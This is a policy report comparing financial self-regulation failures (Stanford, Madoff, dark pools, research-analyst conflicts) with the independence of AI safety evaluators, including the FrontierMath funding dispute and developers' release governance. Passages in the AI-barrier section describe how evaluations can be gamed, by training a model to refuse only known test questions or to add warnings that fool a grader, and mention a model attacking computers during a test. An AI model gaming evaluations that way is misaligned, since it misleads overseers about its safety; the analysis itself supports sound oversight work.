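In January 2015 the exchanges, which by then belonged to BATS Global Markets, agreed to pay a $14 million penalty, which the SEC (2015) called its largest against a national securities exchange. The exchanges had favored some customers by giving them information about the exchanges themselves, whereas other trading venues have misused information about their customers' orders. Exchanges have a commercial reason to please high-frequency firms, which trade in large volumes, but these exchanges would have been at fault whatever their motive.

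### Stanford and Madoff

Allen Stanford's bank in Antigua sold what it called certificates of deposit, a name normally used for safe, fixed-term bank deposits. The bank claimed consistently high returns, but according to the SEC these were invented, and much of the money went into risky investments that were hard to sell. Stanford also owned a Houston brokerage, which sold the certificates to its customers. The NASD was responsible for examining the brokerage, and in 2007 it merged with the NYSE's regulatory arm to form the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA).

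After the scheme collapsed, FINRA's board set up a committee to find out what had gone wrong. Bowsher, Brown and colleagues (2009), in *Report of the 2009 Special Review Committee on FINRA's Examination Program*, counted credible warnings from at least five sources between 2003 and 2005. One was a letter of September 2003 in which an anonymous insider called the business a "massive Ponzi scheme". An analyst in Washington passed the letter to the SEC after deciding that certificates of deposit were not securities and so fell outside the NASD's powers. Staff in the Dallas office, which examined the brokerage, first saw the letter in May 2009.

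In July 2005 the SEC sent the Dallas office a five-page letter explaining why the returns looked too good to be true. The examiner investigating the certificates misread it and thought the SEC had taken over the case, so he or she stopped pursuing them. A colleague with no legal training then had to assess whether the certificates were securities, while an enforcement lawyer kept telling the staff they were not. This second examination ended in a $10,000 fine over advertising.

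The staff had overlooked another way to establish jurisdiction. Some customers had sold shares to buy the certificates, and checking for such sales could have given the NASD grounds to pursue fraud even if the certificates were not securities. A fraud investigation did not begin until January 2008, and the SEC shut the scheme down in February 2009. Bowsher and colleagues estimate that investors had about $1.5 billion in the certificates in October 2004 and $7.2 billion when the scheme ended.

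FINRA had much less evidence against Bernard Madoff. His firm ran a genuine market-making business, which the NASD and then FINRA had examined at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. He ran a Ponzi scheme from a separate floor, used different bank accounts for it and left it out of the records he gave examiners. The fraud cost investors an estimated $64 billion and became known only when he confessed in December 2008.

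The 2005 books of Cohmad, a brokerage that Madoff partly owned, contained at least one clue to his scheme. Cohmad brought investors into the scheme and received large payments from Madoff's firm, which it told examiners were fees for sending trades to the NYSE. Such fees should vary with the amount of trading, but the books show exactly $581,150.17 in each of May, June, September and October.

Both cases involved possible conflicts of interest. A former head of the NASD's Dallas office became Stanford's compliance chief in 2006, and Madoff and several relatives had held posts at Nasdaq, the NASD or FINRA. Bowsher and colleagues found no sign that either connection had influenced an examination. But all four members of their committee sat on FINRA's board, and the committee's lawyers interviewed only current FINRA employees.

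The committee's recommendations included better training, shared records, and checks of firms' claims against outside sources such as banks. FINRA also set up an office to detect fraud.

### Independence and competence

Moving an overseer to a different owner would address only some of the causes of these failures.

| Cause | Example | Would separate ownership help? |
|---|---|---|
| Capture by members | Market makers sat on the NASD committees that decided whether to bring charges | Yes, if members also lost those seats |
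| Dependence on revenue | The NASD treated wide spreads mainly as a threat to its business, since companies might move their shares to the NYSE | Yes, if the overseer no longer shared in the market's income |
| Thin resources | The NASD's routine 2005 examination of Stanford's brokerage changed hands because the lead examiner had too many cases, and ended in 2007 | Only if the new owner spent more |
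| Lack of skill | CBOE's investigators did not know what a failed delivery was | No |
| Lack of data | FINRA's examiners relied mainly on what Madoff's firm told them | No, and it could make access harder |

The first two are failures of independence, and the last two are mostly failures of competence. Thin resources can be either, because managers who do not want to find misconduct have little reason to pay for people who could find it. Looking at what the overseer did when its members wanted action helps to tell which. The NASD found the staff to pursue users of the small-order system, so a general shortage of money does not explain why it neglected complaints against market makers.

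The NYSE's failure is harder to classify. The exchange ignored its own auditors for six years and treated repeated violations as minor, which suggests that it had little desire to uncover misconduct. But some of its investigators did not understand how the alerts worked or how specialists entered trades. The SEC described these failures in detail but did not attribute them to pressure from the specialist firms, so a lack of independence is only an inference, though a reasonable one.

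The Madoff case is the clearest example of incompetence because the SEC, a government agency that does not answer to brokers, also missed the fraud. A review for the SEC's inspector general found that the agency's examiners had not checked the trades Madoff reported against data from an independent source (SEC, 2009). If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious.

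Some failures are operational and unrelated to policing anyone. *SEC Fines NYSE $9m for Opening Auction Glitch* (Markets Media, March 2026) reported a penalty for an error three years earlier, when the exchange accidentally ran its main and backup systems at the same time and failed to hold opening auctions in more than 2,800 securities.

Like a self-regulatory organization, an AI evaluator can fail because it lacks independence or because it lacks competence. A team that doesn't know how to draw out a model's dangerous abilities will probably report that the model is safe, whoever owns the team. If the team moves to a new owner and loses access to the developer's internal records, it may become more independent but less competent.

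### The case for self-regulation

The SEC defended self-regulation in the same 1996 report that criticized the NASD. The agency argued that people in the industry understand the industry's products and practices and should be able to respond quickly to problems. It said they also supplement the government's resources, which reduces the need for a large bureaucracy, and can hold one another to higher ethical standards than the law requires.

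The argument about cost is serious because there is so much to supervise. At the end of 2008, FINRA had about 2,800 employees overseeing nearly 4,900 firms and 665,000 individual brokers. The CBOE case weakens the argument from expertise, because the experts there had not read the rules. Still, the SEC kept self-regulation after each of these scandals and focused on changing how the organizations worked. Exchanges have since handed much of their supervision to outside bodies.

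Enforcement orders also give a skewed picture of self-regulation, because the SEC has no reason to write an order about an SRO that catches a dishonest broker early. Bowsher and colleagues report that FINRA and its predecessors expelled an average of 21 firms and banned 433 individuals each year from 2004 to 2008, and obtained an average of $105 million a year for customers. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the published failures alone. In 1996 the SEC listed only four recent enforcement actions against SROs, the earliest from 1980, which could mean that failures were rare or that the SEC seldom looked for them.

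Enforcement counts are hard to interpret as successes because they can reflect how closely a regulator is watching. In 1994, the NASD brought two formal cases against members of both the NASD and the NYSE for refusing to honor a quoted price. It brought thirteen the following year, after learning that the SEC was concerned. Enforcement totals also include penalties that don't address a firm's main misconduct. Stanford's brokerage paid fines of $10,000 over its advertising and $20,000 for holding on to customers' checks, and both presumably count as successes.

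## Information barriers

An information barrier is a set of rules and technical controls that stop one part of a business from seeing or using another part's information. It lets an owner keep two conflicting functions and costs much less than selling one. Regulators in the US and Europe rely heavily on barriers, although enforcement cases and at least one large study suggest that information often gets through.

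### How a barrier is built

The CFTC's proposal combines a binding rule with guidance on what the agency would accept. Under the guidance, an exchange would keep its trading platform, surveillance systems and records logically separate from its affiliate's systems. It would also control access to every other system that might leak non-public information, and monitor for any access by the affiliate. The exchange could still give the affiliate any information it gives to all traders, and information that concerns only the affiliate or its customers.

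The two companies could share payroll, accounting and other administrative staff, as well as the technology staff who keep the exchange's systems secure and running. They could not share lawyers or compliance officers, though the CFTC asks for comment on this. A compliance officer who worked for both might learn of an investigation into the affiliate while being responsible for defending it. The exchange operator MIAX had suggested banning affiliates from sharing senior compliance and risk officers, but thought they could safely share internal audit and cybersecurity. The exchange would also need its own offices, with physical barriers and a way to detect visits by the affiliate's staff.

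The exchange would have to record every conflict with the affiliate and how it was resolved. If it dropped an inquiry into the affiliate, for example, an inspector could later look up the reason. But the exchange's own staff would decide what counts as a conflict, so the log would probably omit cases they failed to notice or preferred to ignore.

The binding text on systems, staff, offices and records mentions only affiliated futures brokers, while the guidance also covers affiliated trading firms. This may be a drafting error, since the CFTC considers trading firms the more serious problem. The agency left most of the detail in guidance because many exchanges already work this way, and it feared that a fixed rule would add costs without much benefit.

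The SEC has attached a further condition when allowing stock exchanges to own brokers that send them orders. The exchange's parent company must have controls to ensure that the broker does not change its systems based on non-public information about the exchange's plans until similar members can get the same information. Suppose an exchange intends to introduce a new type of order in June. Even without seeing any customer orders, a broker that hears about the plan in January can have its software ready on the first day, while its rivals may need until autumn.

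### Lending and trading in German banks

A bank that lends to a company often learns important news before investors do. The borrower may have to warn the bank of a bad year, or may ask it to finance a takeover. EU law forbids the bank from trading on this information, but its traders may keep trading the borrower's shares if a barrier keeps the information from them.

*Know Your Customer* (Haselmann, Leuz and Schreiber, 2023) tested these barriers using the German central bank's register of loans and the financial regulator's record of every trade by banks with a German license, two confidential datasets that the authorities had not previously linked. The study covers about 168 million trades around 39,994 corporate events from 2012 to 2017. It treats a bank as having a lending relationship with a company if the bank is the company's largest lender or provides at least a quarter of its loans.

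Unscheduled events, such as profit warnings, were the most informative because even an expert would struggle to predict them. A bank traded in the right direction if it bought before good news and sold afterwards, or did the reverse around bad news. Someone flipping a coin for each trade would do this 25% of the time, and the banks did it 25.7% of the time across all events. When the news was unscheduled and moved the share price by more than 2%, a lending relationship raised the chance by 6.2 percentage points. The banks earned roughly €400,000 more per quarter from trading each borrower's shares than from trading other companies' shares. A relationship bank had 11 such borrowers on average, so the total was more than €4 million a quarter.

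The banks' advantage in trading a borrower's shares was absent before the lending relationship began and disappeared when it ended. This is evidence against the innocent explanation that banks lend to companies they understand well and so trade their shares well too. Haselmann and colleagues also looked at events involving a borrower and a second company to which the bank did not lend, such as a joint venture. The bank was about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the second company's shares in the right direction around these events, but it had no such advantage in those shares at other times.

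The researchers could not observe the information crossing the barrier. Some of the trading looks deliberate, since the banks built their positions through many small trades. The effect also vanished for news that moved the price by more than 10%, the kind regulators would be most likely to investigate. Other traders seem to have suspected something, because they gave the banks worse prices on borrowers' shares in private deals, where they knew they were trading with the banks.

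Information might also leak unintentionally. Banking rules require risk managers to see both the loans and the trading positions, so they work above the barrier. Suppose the traders have bet against a company's shares, and the lending department learns that the company is about to receive a takeover offer. A risk manager cannot tell the traders about the offer but may order them to reduce the bet, and the traders could take that order as a hint. The banks were indeed more likely to close positions that were about to lose money from unscheduled news, though a direct leak could produce the same pattern.

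From July 2016, German law required banks with very large trading operations to move trading for their own account into a separate subsidiary. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the change. The law is a weak test of separation because it had many exemptions, the subsidiary stayed under the same owner, and risk management remained centralized.

Earlier research is mixed. In the literature that Haselmann and colleagues review, Massa and Rehman (2008) found that mutual funds traded profitably in companies that borrowed from affiliated banks. Griffin and colleagues (2012) found little evidence that investment banks advising on takeovers, or their clients, traded on what the advisers knew. They argued that most contrary findings came from coarse quarterly data. That criticism doesn't apply to the German study, which used individual trades. But the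 German study and Griffin and colleagues' study examined different kinds of banking relationship, so both may be right.

### Two dark pools

A dark pool is a private trading venue that hides customers' orders until they are filled. Investors use dark pools for large trades because other traders who learn that a pension fund wants a million shares can buy first and push up the price.

Pipeline opened a dark pool in 2004 and advertised it as "predator-proof". It also owned a trading firm, set up to make sure customers found someone to trade with. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Pipeline Trading Systems LLC* (2011), this affiliate took part in 97.5% of the volume in the first four months and about 80% through 2009. The affiliate tried to guess what customers wanted, traded in the same direction elsewhere, and then filled their orders in the pool. Pipeline twice changed the affiliate's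 name or moved its operations to another subsidiary to obscure the connection.

Pipeline told customers that affiliates got no advantage and could not see customers' orders. For the first year and a half, however, the executive who had designed the pool also managed the affiliate, and he received customers' identities and order details, generally after the trades. Most of the affiliate's advantages came from knowing how the pool worked. Pipeline gave the affiliate internal software documents, the exact limits of a random delay intended to confuse predatory traders, and a data feed that Pipeline refused to give at least one other trader for fear of abuse. The affiliate also influenced the minimum order sizes, another of the pool's protections.

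Pipeline told the affiliate how it graded trades. Pipeline compared the price a customer received with the average market price from ten minutes before the trade to ten minutes after. Suppose a customer asks to buy when the price is $20.00, and the affiliate's buying elsewhere pushes it to $20.10. If the affiliate waits 15 minutes and then sells to the customer at $20.10, the grade will look fine because the price rose before the measurement began. Customers who traded with the affiliate got worse prices, measured against the market price when they placed their orders, although the SEC noted that other factors may have caused much of the difference.

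Investment Executive reported that Pipeline paid $1 million to settle the case and two of its executives paid $100,000 each, all without admitting or denying the findings. Mondo Visione's *Pipeline Ends Affiliate's Role In Block Market, Will Divest* (2011) quoted Pipeline's new chairman as saying that a majority of clients were uncomfortable trading on Pipeline while the affiliate had access. Pipeline cut off the affiliate and decided to sell it.

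The information barrier at the brokerage ITG failed in a simpler way. ITG ran a dark pool called POSIT and advertised that it never traded for its own account. In April 2010 it secretly started a small trading desk, Project Omega. The compliance department's written instructions prohibited Omega from seeing customers' orders, and most of the team had a separate office.

However, the executive in charge of Omega also ran POSIT and ITG's other trading products. He kept his old office and his access to customers' data. The SEC (2015) found that he designed a strategy around a live feed of customers' orders. If a customer wanted to buy a share quoted at $10.00 to $10.02, Omega could buy it elsewhere at $10.00 and sell it to the customer in POSIT at $10.02. Omega's designated supervisor spent at least three-quarters of his time on his previous job, which involved dealing with customers. At least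 140 employees, including three hourly interns, could see POSIT's confidential data.

The compliance department learned of the feed in December 2010, when the executive admitted using it. Until then he had misdescribed the strategies to the department. ITG removed the feed and restarted Omega within weeks under the same executive, who could still see customers' identities. It closed the desk and dismissed him in July 2011. ITG had to give up the roughly $2.1 million Omega had brought in, with interest, and pay an $18 million penalty. It admitted the facts.

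In a later case, the SEC alleged that practically anyone at the trading firm Virtu, including those who traded for the firm itself, could open a database of customers' completed trades through two widely known sets of shared logins. According to Investment Executive, the firm did not track who had looked, so it could not determine whether its traders had used the information. If each employee had used a personal login, the records might have shown whether they had. The SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025) records a $2.5 million penalty, with no admission of wrongdoing and the remaining claims dismissed.

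### What an AI barrier should block

An information barrier should keep the evaluators' questions and unfinished conclusions from the people who train and sell the model. It should still let evaluators see the developer's secrets, because their work would be worse without them. To find out what a model can do, evaluators may need a version without its safeguards, details of how the developer trained it, and records of earlier incidents.

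| Information | Evaluators | People who train or sell the model |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected model, training details, incident records | Need access | Have access as their work requires |
| Harms covered and thresholds | Need access | Should know them in advance |
| Test questions, answers and detailed grading methods | Need access | Should not see them while the test is in use |
| Draft findings | Write them | Should see them only to correct facts or deal with an urgent danger |
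| Final findings | Write them | Need them to fix the model |

Developers need to know the standard they must meet. If an evaluator will test whether a model helps with biological weapons, the training team should train the model to refuse such help. But if the team knows the exact questions, it can teach the model to refuse only those and still answer similar ones. Knowing the grading method can be just as useful, as it was to Pipeline's affiliate. If an automatic grader marks any answer containing a warning as safe, a developer can train the model to add warnings to dangerous instructions.

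A developer that promises not to train on the test questions can still use them to choose a model that looks safer than it is. Suppose it has 20 versions of a model, each of which would give an unsafe answer to half of all possible questions. It tries every version on the same 50-question test and keeps the one with the fewest unsafe answers. If chance affects each version's score independently, that version will give unsafe answers to only about 37% of the test questions on average. But it is no safer than the others, and would give unsafe answers to about 50% of a fresh set of questions.

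An AI barrier also needs people above it, with access to both sides, because the executives who decide on a release need the test results and usually direct the training as well. The training team would learn roughly where the model failed from an order to "do more work on refusals about nerve agents," much as a trader can infer confidential information from a risk manager's order. Some leakage is unavoidable if the model is to be fixed, but the executives can limit it by waiting for the final findings before they order changes, and the evaluators can then retest with new questions.

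Draft findings need protection because a sales manager who sees a draft can press for softer wording before anyone outside the company knows what the evaluators first wrote. But developers also have a legitimate interest in correcting mistakes and removing trade secrets. As a compromise, the evaluators could file a dated copy with the board or an outside body before the developer comments, so that someone could see what changed. Evaluators should report urgent dangers to the developer at once, such as a model attacking real computers during a test, rather than wait for the final report.

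Information barriers are harder to maintain around owned evaluators because the developer usually runs their computers. Its engineers may be able to read the evaluators' files unless the company restricts and records their access. Outside evaluators have a similar problem when they test a model over the internet, because their questions pass through the developer's servers and the developer may keep a copy. The developer can offer a service that stores nothing, but the evaluators would normally have to trust that it does so. They could avoid the problem by running the model on their own machines, though developers guard the necessary files closely. They could also write new questions for each round, which is expensive.

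The SEC's condition on exchange-owned brokers would also suit an owned evaluator that tests several developers' models. If the evaluator's owner learned in January that a new cyberattack test was coming in June, the owner could start adapting its models months before its rivals. The evaluator could prevent this by telling all the developers about changes to its tests at the same time.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

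FrontierMath is a set of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. It measures general ability, so developers want a high score on it, but they usually have reason to prefer a low score on tests of dangerous abilities. Leaked questions make both kinds of test less reliable.

On December 20, 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25% on Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark. Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the benchmark the same day. A few weeks later, a forum post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about this support. They had signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch had told them not to email the problems or use online editors. The post argued that most had therefore assumed only Epoch would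 have the questions and answers.

Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that this had been a mistake. He said the contract had barred Epoch from revealing the funder or OpenAI's access to the data until around the launch of o3, and that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Some of the mathematicians had heard that an AI lab was paying, but not which one. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, though only verbally.

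Epoch AI set out the terms of its contract with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. It had approached several possible funders before OpenAI commissioned 300 problems. OpenAI owned the problems and could see them and their solutions, except for a set of 50 whose solutions it would not receive. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions. It also conceded that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor.

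OpenAI denied misusing its access, and one of its researchers, Nat McAleese, said the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". Besiroglu pointed out that AI companies benefit from tests their models have not seen. Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed OpenAI's score was accurate but said Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had tested o3 on the held-out problems, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch was still preparing those problems, though Besiroglu's reply had given the impression that they were ready.

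Critics wanted OpenAI to put its promise in writing. One contributor doubted that this would help much, since nobody outside the company could check whether it had kept the promise. Others worried less about training than about OpenAI using the scores to choose between experimental models. McAleese's statement also covers that use for o1 and o3, but outsiders could not verify that promise either.

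Epoch later ran its own test of the released o3, which scored around 10%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI's o3 AI model scores lower*. The gap between this score and OpenAI's has several innocent explanations. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have given the model better tools or more computing time, and notes that the two tests used different sets of problems (180 for OpenAI, 290 for Epoch). OpenAI had also published a lower figure in December that matched Epoch's result.

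Epoch improved the barrier when it added a harder group of problems called Tier 4. OpenAI received 28 of the 48 problems with their solutions, and Epoch withheld the other 20 problems and their solutions. Withholding the problems gives stronger protection than withholding only the solutions, because a company that has the problems can pay mathematicians to solve them.

The split also makes it possible to look for signs of cheating. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved eight problems at least once, five of them in the held-out set. The model thus solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had not seen and 11% of those it had, the opposite of what one would expect if the company had trained on the problems it could see. But the numbers are small. If every problem were equally hard and access made no difference, at least five of the eight solved problems would be in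 the held-out set about 18% of the time. The held-out problems may also be easier.

Epoch AI's public benchmark page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, now states that OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. It also reports that in June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems across the whole benchmark and removed another 12, after finding errors in 42% of the original set. Problems this hard would contain errors anyway, but secrecy probably let them last longer because few mathematicians could check the answers. More reviewers would catch more errors, but each could also leak the questions.

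## Protecting the people who evaluate

An information barrier controls what evaluators know and who sees their drafts, but it doesn't protect an evaluator from a manager who dislikes the conclusion and sets next year's bonus. Investment banks have long had this problem with their research analysts, who publish opinions on companies that the bank wants as clients. A "sell" rating can cost the bank a fee worth many times the analyst's salary. Evaluators at a developer-owned organization are in a harder position because they are evaluating their own employer.

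### Research analysts before 2003

A large investment bank underwrites share offerings, selling a company's new shares to investors for a fee. It also employs analysts who tell investors whether to buy those shares. Investors paid for this research mostly through commissions on their trades, and by the late 1990s banking fees covered much of its cost.

Sometimes an employer fired an analyst who caused trouble. In March 1990 Marvin Roffman, who covered casinos for the brokerage Janney Montgomery Scott, told the Wall Street Journal that the new Trump Taj Mahal in Atlantic City would struggle after its first months. Donald Trump, who owned the casino, threatened to sue the brokerage unless Roffman apologized or the firm fired him. Roffman signed an apology, then withdrew it, and the brokerage fired him. The casino entered bankruptcy in 1991, and arbitrators ordered the brokerage to pay Roffman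 $750,000.

More often, banks rewarded analysts for helping to win deals. In April 2002 Eliot Spitzer, New York's attorney general, published internal emails from Merrill Lynch. In them Henry Blodget, the bank's best-known internet analyst, called one company a "piece of junk" while his team was recommending its shares. When Merrill set bonuses, it asked analysts how their coverage had helped win and complete banking deals.

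Jack Grubman covered telecommunications at Salomon Smith Barney, part of Citigroup. In November 1999 he raised his rating of AT&T after Citigroup's chief executive, who sat on AT&T's board, asked him to take a fresh look at the company. AT&T then chose Salomon as a lead underwriter when it sold shares in its wireless business. According to the SEC, the bank earned $63 million from that offering.

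### The settlement and Rule 2241

In April 2003 ten banks agreed to pay about $1.4 billion to settle with the SEC, Spitzer and other regulators, without admitting or denying the allegations. The Global Research Analyst Settlement consisted of $875 million in penalties and surrendered profits, $432.5 million for independent research and $80 million for investor education. Two more banks joined in 2004. Blodget paid $4 million and Grubman $15 million, and both accepted lifetime bans from the industry.

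The banks kept their research departments but had to separate them from banking. Bankers could no longer influence which companies the analysts covered or how much the analysts earned, and analysts stopped attending sales pitches. Research got its own offices and legal and compliance staff. When analysts and bankers discussed certain matters, a chaperone from the legal or compliance department had to be present. In 2010 the banks and the SEC asked the court to relax several terms. The judge accepted most of the changes but refused to let analysts and bankers talk without the chaperone.

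For five years, each bank also had to offer its customers research from at least three independent firms alongside its own. An independent consultant selected the firms so the bank couldn't pick flattering ones. The requirement ended in 2009, and the independent firms lost their guaranteed buyers.

FINRA's Rule 2241, in force since 2015, now carries most of the settlement's protections. It replaced rules that the NASD and NYSE had introduced in 2002, and applies to every FINRA member that publishes research on shares, with some exemptions for small firms. Its main provisions are:

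- **Supervision.** Bankers may not supervise analysts or influence their pay. Senior managers set the research budget without the bankers' involvement.
- **Pay.** A committee that reports to the board reviews the pay of each lead analyst every year. It has to consider the quality of the research and how well the recommendations turned out, and may not reward contributions to banking deals.
- **Review before publication.** Bankers may not see a report in advance. The company that the report is about may check facts in extracts, but may not see the summary, the rating or the target price.
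- **Retaliation.** Nobody at the firm may punish or threaten an analyst for an unfavorable report that could hurt the firm's business.
- **Disclosure.** The firm publishes the percentages of its ratings that amount to buy, hold and sell, and the share of companies in each group that are recent banking clients.

The ban on retaliation still lets the firm dismiss an analyst for other reasons, so a dispute is likely to be about the firm's real reason for the dismissal. The other provisions are easier to enforce because an inspector can look up who attended the pay committee or received a draft.

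An AI developer could adopt the disclosure provision almost unchanged. It could publish how many times its evaluators found a model below a danger threshold, above it, or too close to call, and how often managers accepted each kind of finding. Outsiders could then at least see a long run of favorable close calls.

### Ratings before and after the reforms

Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied companies that went public in 1990 and 1991. Once analysts were free to publish, those at the lead underwriter issued 50% more buy recommendations on a company than analysts elsewhere. Investors seem to have discounted the underwriters' recommendations, since share prices rose 2.7% on those and 4.4% on other analysts'. But they didn't discount them enough, because over the following year the shares that underwriters recommended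 did about 18 percentage points worse than those that other analysts recommended.

The analysts may still have been sincere. A company choosing an underwriter may prefer a bank whose analyst already admires it, and that analyst's recommendation will be sincere but wrong. Michaely and Womack favored a conflict of interest as the explanation, partly because the same banks' recommendations generally did better on companies they hadn't taken public. The distinction matters for AI because people who join a developer may sincerely think its approach is safe. Rules on pay and supervision can protect evaluators who have doubts, but they won't make a convinced evaluator more skeptical.

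*Comparing the Stock Recommendation Performance of Investment Banks and Independent Research Firms* (Barber, Lehavy and Trueman, 2007) covered February 1996 to June 2003. Independent firms' buy recommendations beat the investment banks' by 0.031 percentage points a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year. Most of the difference came from the period after technology shares peaked in March 2000, when it exceeded 17 points a year. Banks were apparently slow to downgrade companies whose prospects had worsened, especially those that had recently sold new shares.

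On hold and sell recommendations, the banks beat the independents by about 4.5 points a year. Bank analysts may have been more skilled or better informed, and a negative rating probably needed strong evidence because it went against the employer's interest. An owned evaluator's finding that a model is dangerous also goes against its owner's interest, so outsiders can trust it more than a finding that the model is safe.

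Analysts' ratings became much less optimistic around the time of the reforms. Barber and colleagues (2006) found that buy ratings fell from 74% of all ratings in mid-2000 to 42% in mid-2003, while sell ratings rose from 2% to 17%. Share prices also collapsed, so the new rules can't explain the whole change. *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that analysts whose banks had underwritten a company's shares were no longer more likely than others to issue an optimistic rating, though they were still reluctant to issue a pessimistic one. Optimistic ratings became more informative, but ratings as a whole became less so.

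*Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller, 2017) found that analysts' bias toward banking clients fell substantially at the banks that settled. At other banks, the bias was strong both before and after the settlement, although they were also subject to the new NASD and NYSE rules. General rules on supervision and pay therefore seem to have done little on their own. The settling banks faced stricter terms, paid large penalties and had their emails published in newspapers, and it is hard to tell which of these changed their behavior.

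The settlement also did not end misconduct at the banks that signed it. In 2010 Toys "R" Us invited ten firms, several of them parties to the settlement, to compete for a planned share offering. The company asked their analysts to present their views before it chose underwriters. FINRA found that the firms had used their analysts to solicit the business, and that most had offered favorable research. It fined the ten a total of $43.5 million in 2014, although the offering never took place.

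### A separate line to the board

The CFTC proposes a separate reporting line for an exchange's examiners, which would protect them as the settlement protected analysts. If the head of examinations reports to the executive responsible for revenue, that executive can end an awkward inquiry without forbidding it, for example by moving the examiner to more urgent work. Reporting to the board makes this harder, as long as the board also controls the examiners' budget and pay.

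Many exchanges already have a suitable body, the regulatory oversight committee. Under CFTC guidance, exchanges should be "particularly vigilant" about conflicts between their regulatory duties and their commercial interests. The guidance describes a committee of only public directors, who are board members with no significant tie to the exchange. The committee supervises the chief regulatory officer and reviews the regulatory budget and the hiring, dismissal and pay of regulatory staff. It also writes an annual assessment of how the regulatory program is working. Having such a committee is currently an "acceptable practice", a recognized way to comply, but an exchange may comply in another way. The proposal includes a new regulation on board composition, these committees and disciplinary panels.

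Outside directors work part-time and depend on managers for most of what they know. At the NYSE, internal auditors had warned for years about weak surveillance of specialists, so a committee there would have needed to read the warnings and insist on a response. It helps if regulatory staff can speak to the committee without a manager in the room.

### Who can stop a release

At OpenAI, evaluators' findings go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. According to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the group recommends what safeguards a model needs, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The company promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it must also have safeguards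 in place during development, even if it doesn't intend to release the model.

The advisory group therefore has no veto. The board committee has more power, since OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee could delay a launch until the company had dealt with safety concerns. To use that power, the committee has to learn of a problem in time, and it would probably have to learn of it from people the chief executive employs.

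OpenAI has changed these procedures several times in 2026. In May it published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), for regulators in California and the European Union, while keeping the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its internal practice. The new document's processes apply to models OpenAI has released. They cover models used only inside the company in some cases, for the risk that a model gets around human oversight. By August OpenAI was preparing another version of the *Preparedness Framework* and had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

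OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, went further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of this kind. Ideally this would be a safety case, an organized, evidence-based argument that a system's risks are acceptable. Aviation and nuclear power use such cases, but OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" for AI because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

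OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, divides a model's lifecycle into research, internal deployment and external deployment. OpenAI now requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. This improves on a single review before launch, which would miss internal use. A safety case also leaves a record, so if evaluators wrote that a safeguard had failed and executives went ahead, a later reader could find both the warning and the decision. But the company still writes and reviews the case, so a stage review protects dissenting evaluators only if the case records their dissent.

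At Anthropic, these arrangements center on the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the 2025 version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors and whose members have no financial stake in the company. Staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to the officer, or to the board if the complaint concerned the officer. Anthropic gave the post to Jared Kaplan in 2024. As a co-founder and the chief science officer, he understands the models well but is hardly a disinterested judge of whether to release them. In 2025, at least, the Frontier Red Team belonged to the policy division rather than the groups that train models, which put some distance between the testers and the people whose work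 they tested.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is less specific about people. Under the September 2025 version, the company can externally deploy a model that has reached a dangerous capability level only after the "appropriate" governance function finds the model's safety case adequate. An earlier version gave examples, including the company's AGI Safety Council and its Responsibility and Safety Council. Such councils are made up of the group's employees, and the framework gives evaluators no separate route to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent.

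Outsiders can read these documents but can't easily tell how they work in practice. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors test a developer's models and also examine how it makes safety decisions, using governance records and staff interviews. An auditor could then compare what the evaluators recommended with what the executives approved.

### Pay, shares and dissent

Bank analysts are not allowed to earn bonuses for helping to win deals, but AI evaluators commonly own shares in the company whose models they test. Those shares give them a financial reason to avoid bad findings, even if no manager pressures them. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year and has shares worth $3 million. If a bad finding delays a launch and lowers the company's value by 2%, the evaluator loses $60,000, or a fifth of a year's salary.

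A developer could remove most of this incentive by paying evaluators in cash or in a broad fund instead of company shares. It would have to pay them a lot, because their colleagues may hold shares worth more than their salaries, and the best evaluators would otherwise leave for the teams that train models. Company shares also give evaluators some reason to worry about a disaster that would ruin the company, although that reason is weak if they can sell within a year or two.

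Bonuses for accuracy, as in Rule 2241, are harder to arrange for evaluators than for analysts, because a firm can judge an analyst's recommendation by the share price within months. A finding that a model is safe may never get a clear test, but a committee could at least check whether outsiders later found a dangerous ability that the evaluators had missed.

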